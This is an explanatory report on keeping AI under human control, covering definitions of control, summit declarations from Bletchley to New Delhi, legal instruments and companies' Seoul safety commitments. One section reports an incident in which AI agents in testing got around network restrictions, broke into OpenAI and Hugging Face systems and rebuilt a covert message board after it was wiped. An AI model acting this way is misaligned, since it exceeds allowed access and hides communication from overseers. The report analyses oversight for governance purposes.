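# Keeping AI under human control: summits, laws, constitutional clauses and the role of experts

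## What human control means and which instruments can secure it

Human control of artificial intelligence means that people can direct an AI system, stop it and reverse what it does. Since 2023 governments, legislatures and campaigners have proposed ways to secure that control, including summit statements, company pledges, statutes, a treaty and amendments to national constitutions. They have also argued about who should hold it and how much politicians should rely on experts when writing the rules.

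Most of the proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as AI advances, so legislators who need a fixed threshold have tended to base it on training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on providers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). California's law on large AI developers, SB 53, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and counts any later training of the same model towards the total, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI rules (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

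A threshold of this kind is simple to state but becomes outdated. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 releases, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A forum user, backslashN (2026), reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic has since confirmed that the figure includes the later stages of training. So a model can have frontier capabilities without meeting California's legal definition of a frontier model. The state's legislators seem to have expected something like this, since they told its Department of Technology to review the definition every year.

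A few proposals concern a more distant possibility, superintelligence, which is AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts, sets a lower bar for "artificial general intelligence" in its glossary, where the term covers systems that only equal humans across cognitive tasks.

### Approving a decision and controlling it

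Suppose a bank uses software to judge loan applications, and a clerk approves each result before it goes out. She has 200 files a day, which leaves a little over two minutes for each. Her screen shows a score but no reasons. To overrule the software she must write a justification, and her manager counts the files she clears. One morning a fault makes the software refuse everybody from one district. She signs the refusals, so formally a human has decided every case.

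Part of the problem here is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough scrutiny. But a more alert clerk would not have done much better, because nothing on her screen showed that the refusals were wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that putting a human in the decision chain does not establish control, since people can approve decisions they cannot evaluate.

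*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and McKee, 2026) defines control more strictly. Under its definition, a person must be able to notice that something is seriously wrong, contest the decision, halt the system and undo what it has done. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act. The clerk meets almost none of these conditions. She cannot see the fault, she can challenge one file at a time but cannot stop the software at the other desks, and by the time anyone notices, the applicants may have lost the houses they wanted to buy. People tend to forget the requirement of a personal stake, and the clerk's stake is the reverse of what is needed, since she loses something by objecting and nothing by signing.

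An accident with a much simpler machine shows how much that condition matters. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button before a transit employee halted the escalator. He died ten days later. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), who recounts the case in *The Law of Stop*, points out that the hazard was plain and that the button required neither expertise nor permission. One death cannot prove a theory, and bystanders usually do intervene in emergencies. Still, any of the riders could have stopped the escalator, but the person who did was the employee whose job it was.

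Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or limit it beforehand. Their main example is an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026. During internal training and testing, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using to communicate, but the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

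The paper distinguishes two failures in that incident, one of technical control and one of institutional control. Technical control means that someone can monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models includes a rule that they must never resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues call that the right rule for the machine, but ask who has the power to correct it or shut it down.

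Narrow permissions, automatic monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures can provide much of the control the definition asks for without a person approving each action, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows. This matters because nobody can watch every action of a system that takes thousands of them a minute. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add that letting a system run faster than people can respond is itself a decision, which someone should make in advance and answer for. Three of these four authors work on tools for this sort of decision review, so they have an interest in the conclusion, and they concede that their many parallels from banking, aviation and medicine are illustrations, not evidence. The definition is still useful because an outsider can check each of its parts separately.

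### Oversight, and the loss of control

Human oversight is narrower than control. It is the practice, sometimes a legal duty, of having people monitor an AI system and override it when needed. The EU's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. In public oversight, elected bodies, regulators, courts or citizens scrutinize the companies and agencies that build and use AI. A country can have much human oversight and little public oversight, since a laboratory might monitor its models closely without disclosing what it finds.

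Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term more narrowly, only for cases where a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. It reports deep disagreement about whether that will ever happen. The OpenAI incident arguably met the broader definition for some weeks, but it did not meet the stricter one because people did stop it.

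Loss of control does not require a machine to rebel. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes cases in which people passively cede control, which is closer to what the bank did. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further, arguing that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it if the disruption is large enough. The same paper criticizes writers on the subject for often leaving "control" undefined, which makes it unclear what exactly people would lose. Legislation that borrows the phrase "loss of control" has the same problem.

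### From declaration to constitution

The instruments that might secure human control differ in legal force. The weakest is the declaration, a joint political statement by governments that creates no legal duty, so a government that signs one and ignores it risks only embarrassment. In September 2026, for example, a group of national leaders declared in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (website of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

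A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government that no court enforces as such. Many AI developers have made theirs in a safety framework, a published document on how the developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Such promises can be substantial. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators the permanent access of an employee, and cited bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay, can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product. An evaluator with an employee's access and a right to publish can do none of this. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a contract as an intermediate option. It would give an outsider the power to stop work, though they admit that a laboratory facing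 an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad.

A statute, a law that a legislature passes, binds everyone it covers, including those who never promised anything. Courts enforce it, at least within one country's borders. The think tank Brookings describes California's SB 53 similarly, as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises by companies into enforceable public accountability.

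When no statute fits, officials may use one written for another purpose. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access did not return until 1 July. According to Perez, Anthropic contested the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as it followed a transparent process set out in statute.

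A treaty binds the states that ratify it. By signing, a government signals that it accepts the text and means to join, but the state becomes bound only when it later ratifies. In many countries parliament has to approve ratification, which can take years, and some governments sign and never ratify. A treaty also commonly needs a minimum number of ratifications before it binds anyone. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar minimum for an agreement among laboratories, so that no company has to slow down alone. Even when a treaty is in force, it normally binds companies only through the domestic law of the states that joined.

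The constitutional clause ranks highest. It is entrenched, meaning it is harder to change than ordinary law; an amendment may need a two-thirds vote or a referendum, for example. The next majority cannot simply repeal it, and in many countries judges can set aside ordinary laws that conflict with it. But mistakes in the clause are just as hard to correct. If California had put its figure of 10^26 into its constitution, correcting it would take far more than a yearly review.

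The "constitutions" that some AI companies write for their models, such as Anthropic's for Claude, are training and policy documents, not law, and the company can rewrite them without a legislature's approval. They belong with what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls model specifications, which set out how a model should behave and guide its training.

This ranking roughly reflects how hard a rule is to abandon, but it is a poor guide to how much the rule achieves. A state statute with fines may change more behaviour than a treaty without them. A rule can also have legal force without ensuring that anyone can stop an AI system. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping a system. None of the forty had a complete account of how to coordinate a stop or when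 the system may run again.

### Five questions for any rule

Five questions are a better test of an instrument than its name: whom does it bind, what triggers a duty, who checks compliance, what follows a breach, and how easily can someone undo it?

Imagine that a parliament hears about the refused loans and passes a one-sentence law: "A bank that uses AI to decide loan applications shall have a person approve each decision."

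It binds banks. The firm that wrote the faulty software owes nothing under it, and neither does an online lender without a banking licence.

The duty applies only if software "decides", so a bank could avoid it by declaring that its software only recommends. Defining the trigger is harder for frontier models, because the rules must set in advance how dangerous a model has to be before they apply. They can use a compute threshold, based on the amount of computation used in training, or a capability threshold, based on what the model can do, which is closer to the real concern but harder to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. Each laboratory would hold at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Kaplan welcomed the idea but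 sees drawbacks, and the measure doesn't account for the later training in which models learn to write code or solve science problems.

The loan law has no rule on checking, so the bank would check itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning against this. The regulator let the manufacturer check much of its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. An outside checker is not enough either if the company pays for the check, as Enron paid its auditor. They would also want evidence that someone has used or tested the power to stop, since until then it is only a claim.

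A breach has no consequences because the law contains no penalty. Adding one would help only if somebody were prepared to impose it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years. It used many of those powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

The clerk already complies with the law as written. Parliament could rewrite it with her in mind: "Any firm that lends to the public and uses software to score applicants shall name an officer who can suspend the software and reopen its refusals. The financial regulator shall test that power every year, and may fine the firm or suspend the software itself." This version is clumsier, and a good lawyer would still find gaps in it, but it gives definite answers to the first four questions.

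The fifth depends less on the wording than on the kind of law that contains it. As an ordinary statute, the new version lasts until a majority votes to repeal it, or until a finance ministry quietly stops paying for the yearly test. Parliament could make it weaker still by adding a sunset clause, under which the law lapses unless legislators renew it. This would force them to reconsider a rule that technology may have made obsolete. If Parliament instead entrenched the text in the constitution, lenders might still have to name officers to suspend scoring software long after they had stopped using any.

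## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Unlike an entrenched constitutional clause, which can outlast the reasons for it, a summit declaration can be dropped without a vote in any parliament, because the next host can write about something else. Governments have issued declarations at four AI summits so far, at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). TIME describes the series as originally a place to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. The New Delhi declaration, which 90 countries endorsed, compared with 28 at Bletchley, does not contain the word "risk".

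The four declarations are not binding, so none of them sets conditions that would require action, provides for inspections or imposes penalties. Any effect must come from the wording that governments agreed to sign or from the organisations they set up around the meetings.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government called the first summit to work out the next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control", where a model does not do what its makers want. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said the danger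 arose partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

The Bletchley Declaration's commitments are weaker than its warnings. The signers "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, and they resolve to identify risks, understand them "and as appropriate act". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in a fairly short text. The declaration mentions human oversight once, in a list with privacy, fairness and bias.

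Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed along with the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. On the second day a smaller group met the leading AI companies to discuss testing models for safety. *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, lists ten countries and the EU, but not China.

Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute, which a minister described to the UK Parliament as the world's first. Such institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced models, research their safety and write guidance. The other lasting product was a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which grew into the International AI Safety Report.

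### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit six months later. Leaders met by video and agreed a short declaration and an annex on scientific cooperation. Ministers agreed a longer statement the next day. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces all three texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

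The subject had already begun to widen. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", and the ministers gave each its own chapter. But the ministers' chapter on safety is the most exact passage on human control in any of the summit texts. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by getting round safeguards (as the agents in the OpenAI incident did two years later), manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

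The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without extra safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the effort to identify them.

Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul leaders' declaration, the same group that had met the companies at Bletchley. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement. China signed neither, though it had signed at Bletchley. Brazil and Ireland had also signed at Bletchley but did not sign the ministers' statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same participants came to Seoul as to Bletchley, which would mean that China attended but did not sign.

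In the annex, the leaders said they aimed to build an international network for the science of AI safety. It became the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which at the time of the memo linked institutes or equivalent bodies from nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) with the EU's AI Office. The ministers had planned for such institutes to share test data and write testing guidelines together. China was not a member, and Velasco and colleagues warn that a summit series built too closely around the network might discourage China from taking part. AI companies also made safety promises at Seoul, which the next section covers.

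### How officials made the Paris text

A summit text is mostly finished before the leaders arrive. The host writes a draft, and the leaders' sherpas, the personal representatives who prepare the summit, negotiate the wording. The host has usually also chosen the guests and the agenda. Velasco and colleagues point out that a prominent host gives sherpas some leverage to win commitments. A government that dislikes a sentence can ask for a change or decline to endorse the text. Since hosts want many endorsements, a disputed sentence is more likely to become vaguer than stronger.

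France, which co-chaired the third summit with India, renamed it the AI Action Summit and wanted to discuss innovation, investment and AI in the public interest. It announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. President Emmanuel Macron favoured cutting red tape but said AI still needed regulation if people were to trust it, DW reported.

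In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge described how the summit sidelined safety, the original subject of the series. Organisations hurriedly arranged sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and the new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a critic of the summit who wanted it to continue what Bletchley had begun.

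The final summit statement weakened a sentence on AI governance from an earlier draft. According to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by working group chairs Singh and Verdier, the group of 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations had met for seven months to map the fields and needs of AI governance. On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit, the Council of the European Union sent member states a draft, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), in which the participants "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final version, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), they only "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums.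 It is not clear from the drafts who asked for the change.

Little else in the body of the text changed in those last days. The number of participating countries was still given as "XX" on 7 February, but the EU's members had already voted for the Commission to endorse the statement. The vote closed at 19:09 on 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Italy voted in favour but noted that it had too few details to decide whether to join a planned platform for public-interest AI. The public could read a leaked draft in *Leaked*, published by Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy.

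The statement commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the companies' voluntary commitments. It uses the word "risks" once, in a promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", and does not mention human oversight or control. Its main practical results were the public-interest platform, which nine countries founded, and plans for observatories to study AI's effects on energy and jobs.

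### Why the United States and Britain refused

The US government declined to give its reasons, the Law Gazette reported. The closest it came to an explanation was Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Vance said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript, and objected to an overly precautionary approach to regulation. The speech doesn't explain much, because the summit's statement hardly touched on safety and proposed no regulation.

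Press reports of the American objections fit the statement's text better. According to CSIS, the United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that Washington had ruled out any mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final statement leaves out existential risk, but it refers to the UN several times and has a paragraph on energy and the environment. If *The Times* was right, France met one of the three American conditions, and meeting it required no change to the draft of 7 February, which had not mentioned existential risk either.

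Britain said it had not signed because the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. The prime minister's office also cited "opportunity and security" and denied that it was following the Americans, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). When a peer asked about the decision five months later, Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, replied in almost the same words and did not identify a passage that Britain objected to.

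The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who found it hard to see exactly what the government disagreed with. The government had agreed with much of the text and signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Its complaint that the statement was vague was fair. But it did not apply the same standard a year later, when it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, in which neither "governance" nor "national security" appears, perhaps because that text was less ambitious.

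Counts of those who did sign vary, but 58 countries is the best figure. CSIS gives 61 countries and regional blocs. The Law Gazette gives 60 national governments plus the EU and the African Union, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives 61 countries plus the same two. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 60 entries: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Élysée list of 11 February also numbers its countries up to 58, but it repeats Estonia and omits Cambodia, which is on the Canadian list.

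China was among them. Besides Britain and the United States, four of the Bletchley signers are missing from the list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several such countries refused to sign, though a missing name could also mean that a government was slow or sent nobody with authority to sign.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India wanted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South, to focus on access to AI and its benefits, especially for poorer countries. In the declaration, the signers stress affordable computing, open-source applications, training for workers and energy efficiency (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The investment figures were larger than in Paris, with India's electronics minister expecting more than $200 billion for AI and related technology over two years (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the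 New Delhi Declaration*).

In "Secure and Trusted AI", the section closest to the subject of Bletchley, the signers recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "oversight" or "control", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. The signers also welcome, or more often just "take note of", several shared platforms, including the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can use.

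India originally proposed the Commons as an "AI Safety Commons", but negotiators changed "Safety" to "Trusted", according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). The consultancy also found that the final text left out "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's address. It attributes the softening to external pressure but does not say who applied it.

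As in Paris, officials had settled the wording early. The Austrian Parliament's listing, *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), shows that the European Commission told member states in mid-January that it meant to enter talks on the declaration. By 10 February, the revised draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) was almost identical to the final version, which mainly corrects its grammar. Three days later, the Council put the text forward for endorsement. The EU endorsed it, but DGA Group reports that it withheld support from some of the side projects because they duplicated UN work.

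The only remaining task was to collect signatures. India had planned to publish the declaration on Friday 20 February. That day its technology minister had more than 70 signatories and hoped for over 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number", the minister said, as quoted in Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. The declaration came out late on Saturday.

Press totals differ mainly because the list kept growing and some reporters counted organisations. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) gives 86 countries at first publication, and Nolan gives 88 countries and organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The ministry's list now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the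 International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes the United States, Britain and China. Nigeria signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris but is missing from this list, even though the declaration is about spreading the benefits of AI.

### From catastrophe to access

| Text | Countries on the official list | Uses of "risk" or "risks" | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
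| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28, later 29 | 17 | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 | more than 20 | yes | yes | no |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 90 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |

Counting words is a crude method, and the texts differ in length, but the drop between Seoul and Paris is too large for these limitations to explain. The governments wrote about catastrophic harm at Bletchley, models that deceive people in Seoul, digital divides in Paris, and sharing AI's benefits with all of humanity in New Delhi.

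One explanation is that each summit has largely followed the host's national priorities, as Velasco and colleagues observe. France had changed the summit's focus well before negotiators had a final draft. Another explanation is bargaining. The renamed Commons is a fairly clear case, because the host had wanted the word "safety" in the name and had to give it up. American politics had also changed between Seoul and Paris. The New Delhi text does not mention the UN, inclusivity, diversity or existential risk, all of which Washington had reportedly objected to a year earlier, and this time the United States signed. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even as it opposes formal global governance. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight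 and encouraged other countries to build on American technology.

The new subject also bears on human control, because countries without their own AI computing infrastructure depend on foreign suppliers. The United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's total, according to Nolan. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, argued in New Delhi that every government and hospital needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", because a foreign supplier could withdraw its service at any time. Four months later the US export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models worldwide. Access to the off button is only useful if the system stops when someone presses it, and the New Delhi signers agreed nothing about that. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that people had discussed loss of control in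 the corridors "with greater urgency than ever" and then left it out of the official outcome.

### Whether the series is worth keeping

Velasco and colleagues make the fullest case for the summits. They argue that no other forum concentrates on the most capable AI systems, and that regular summits give governments and companies deadlines. At Seoul, for example, governments got companies to promise risk-management plans in time for the Paris summit. They also think that attention from heads of government strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models built on the summit commitments.

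The memo appeared online in January 2026, but its authors finished it before the Paris summit, so its praise covers only Bletchley and Seoul. Some of them also had a stake in the series. Henry de Zoete led Britain's work on Bletchley and was its joint lead negotiator for the Seoul summit, Bengio led the science report, and two others worked at Google DeepMind. They did warn, however, that later hosts might lack the early hosts' expertise in AI safety and that political attention might drift.

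Their remedy was to split each summit into two tracks. A core group of about sixteen members with advanced AI industries or relevant rules would handle the governance of advanced AI, and the leading companies would take part, perhaps as observers. The host could invite a wider group to discuss AI in the public interest. Past, present and future hosts would plan the agenda together, and a small permanent staff would keep track of governments' promises.

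Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing after Paris, wanted to take safety out of the summits. He argued that combining it with access, inclusion and investment would produce watered-down results on all of them, and that Washington would more easily accept a narrow process on the security of advanced models. The disagreement is about whether a host that mainly wants investment would give a safety track any standing. Paris suggests it might not, since the safety sessions ended up in hotels. A separate process would probably have a drawback too, because presidents are less likely to attend a technical meeting, and the memo attributes much of the early success to their presence.

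*From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, argues that the value of a declaration depends on its follow-through, and that New Delhi created no means of enforcement. This objection applies to any summit, however well its agenda is designed. The paper looks to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance for measurable indicators and ways of holding governments to account. The missing thresholds are probably the best example of this lack of enforcement. Ministers from 27 countries set a target date for defining them, and no one had to explain why they missed it.

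Defenders of the summits can reply that Bletchley and Seoul left behind safety institutes, a network between them and a shared scientific report. This is a good reply, though it supports holding the meetings more than it supports the declarations. Britain could have opened its institute without 28 signatures on a declaration, but it is harder to imagine the network or the international report without a meeting where governments agreed to them. These bodies also had staff and work to do between summits, so they did not depend on the next host's interest as the promise of thresholds did. The reply is weaker for Paris and New Delhi, whose new platforms mostly concern other subjects.

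### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. This summit is separate from the UN dialogue DFRLab refers to, which also meets in Geneva. The gaps between summits have grown, from about six months before Seoul to nine before Paris, twelve before New Delhi and sixteen before Geneva. Velasco and colleagues thought six months was too short for proper preparation and recommended annual summits, with a technical meeting in between to review progress on earlier promises.

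They also recommended neutral venues, so that rival AI powers would attend, and Switzerland fits that well. It signed the Bletchley declaration, the ministers' statement at Seoul and the texts from Paris and New Delhi, so it has endorsed both the warning about catastrophic harm and the declaration that leaves risk out. But it is not on the memo's provisional list of core members, and under that plan only core members could bid to host.

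## What companies promised at Seoul and whether they kept it

On 21 May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set their own thresholds for severe risk. The British and South Korean governments announced the promises as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The next day, ministers meeting at Seoul agreed to identify thresholds too, but they never did.

Nine of the first signers were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, just before the Paris summit, according to the news service MLex (2025).

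The text, which is available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments. The companies promise to:

1. assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and check how close a model is to them;
3. explain how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds;
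4. set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below that level;
5. keep investing in their ability to do all this;
6. assign people and resources to keep the first five promises;
7. tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or give away too much commercially sensitive information;
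8. explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

The companies also promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit. This is the easiest promise to check, because it had a deadline and required a public document.

The fourth commitment is the strictest, since it can require a company to abandon a model. But it depends on the thresholds in the second commitment, which each company sets for itself, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". A company that never wants to stop can set them high. The commitments give outsiders no right to inspect and set no penalty for a breach. They apply only to the companies that signed, which do not include DeepSeek or Alibaba. The signers can also change their approach if they publicly explain why.

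### From threshold to decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets two thresholds for a model's biological and chemical capabilities. Both appear in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model is "High" if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It is "Critical" if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention once someone connected it to the right equipment.

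OpenAI's staff test the model, trying to bring out its full capabilities so that they don't underestimate it. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that judges whether the model has reached a threshold. The thresholds are based on threat models, or accounts of how harm might occur, which the same group has already approved.

If the model is rated High, OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it and must protect it from theft during development. If it is rated Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. To prevent misuse, OpenAI aims to make the model resist jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), monitor use and restrict some access to vetted customers. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that the framework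 describes "potential safeguards" without committing OpenAI to any of them.

The staff then write a second report, on the safeguards, and the advisory group assesses the remaining risk and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders make the decision and can do so without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI writes the threshold, runs the test, chooses the safeguards and decides whether they are good enough. Much depends on what counts as "meaningful" help, and OpenAI's own staff decide that while the company loses revenue for as long as a model is held back. The framework provides for third-party stress tests of safeguards and independent security audits, but OpenAI does not commit to an outside audit of whether it followed the framework. It also allows itself to judge its safeguards against competitors' practices, an exception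 that the Seoul text does not contain.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signers

In March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, METR (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. Ten came from the original sixteen signers (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose text was still a draft) and two from later signers, Magic and Nvidia. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, but METR counted neither. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six other signers that had published nothing similar: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

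Zhu (2026) collected every public version of these frameworks for *Silent Revision*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, and still found only twelve developers with one.

Some of the twelve published frameworks leave out things the companies promised. In METR's December 2025 comparison, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. So only eight of the twenty signers had written down when they would stop developing a model, and some of those conditions were weak.

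Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, assessed how weak the twelve frameworks were. They scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company scored above 50% for its commitment to halt. OpenAI promised to halt development at its Critical threshold but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Meta would stop if a model "uniquely" enabled a catastrophic attack, so a model no more dangerous than a rival's might not trigger a stop. xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

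A benchmark from nuclear power is hard for a young field to meet, and the paper acknowledges that low scores may be natural. The scores are also based on documents, so a company with sound habits and a vague framework would do badly. Even so, the companies could have done better. One that copied the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 51%.

### What outside graders found

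The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they write. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to early June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+.

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
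|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | yes | yes | C | C |
| Meta | yes | yes | C- | D+ |
| xAI | yes | yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | yes | no | D- | D- |
| Mistral | yes | no | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | no | no | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | no | no | F | F |

Signing by itself seems to have made little difference. Z.ai and Mistral, which signed and then published nothing, have the same pair of grades as the two companies that never signed. The institute attributes Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own efforts.

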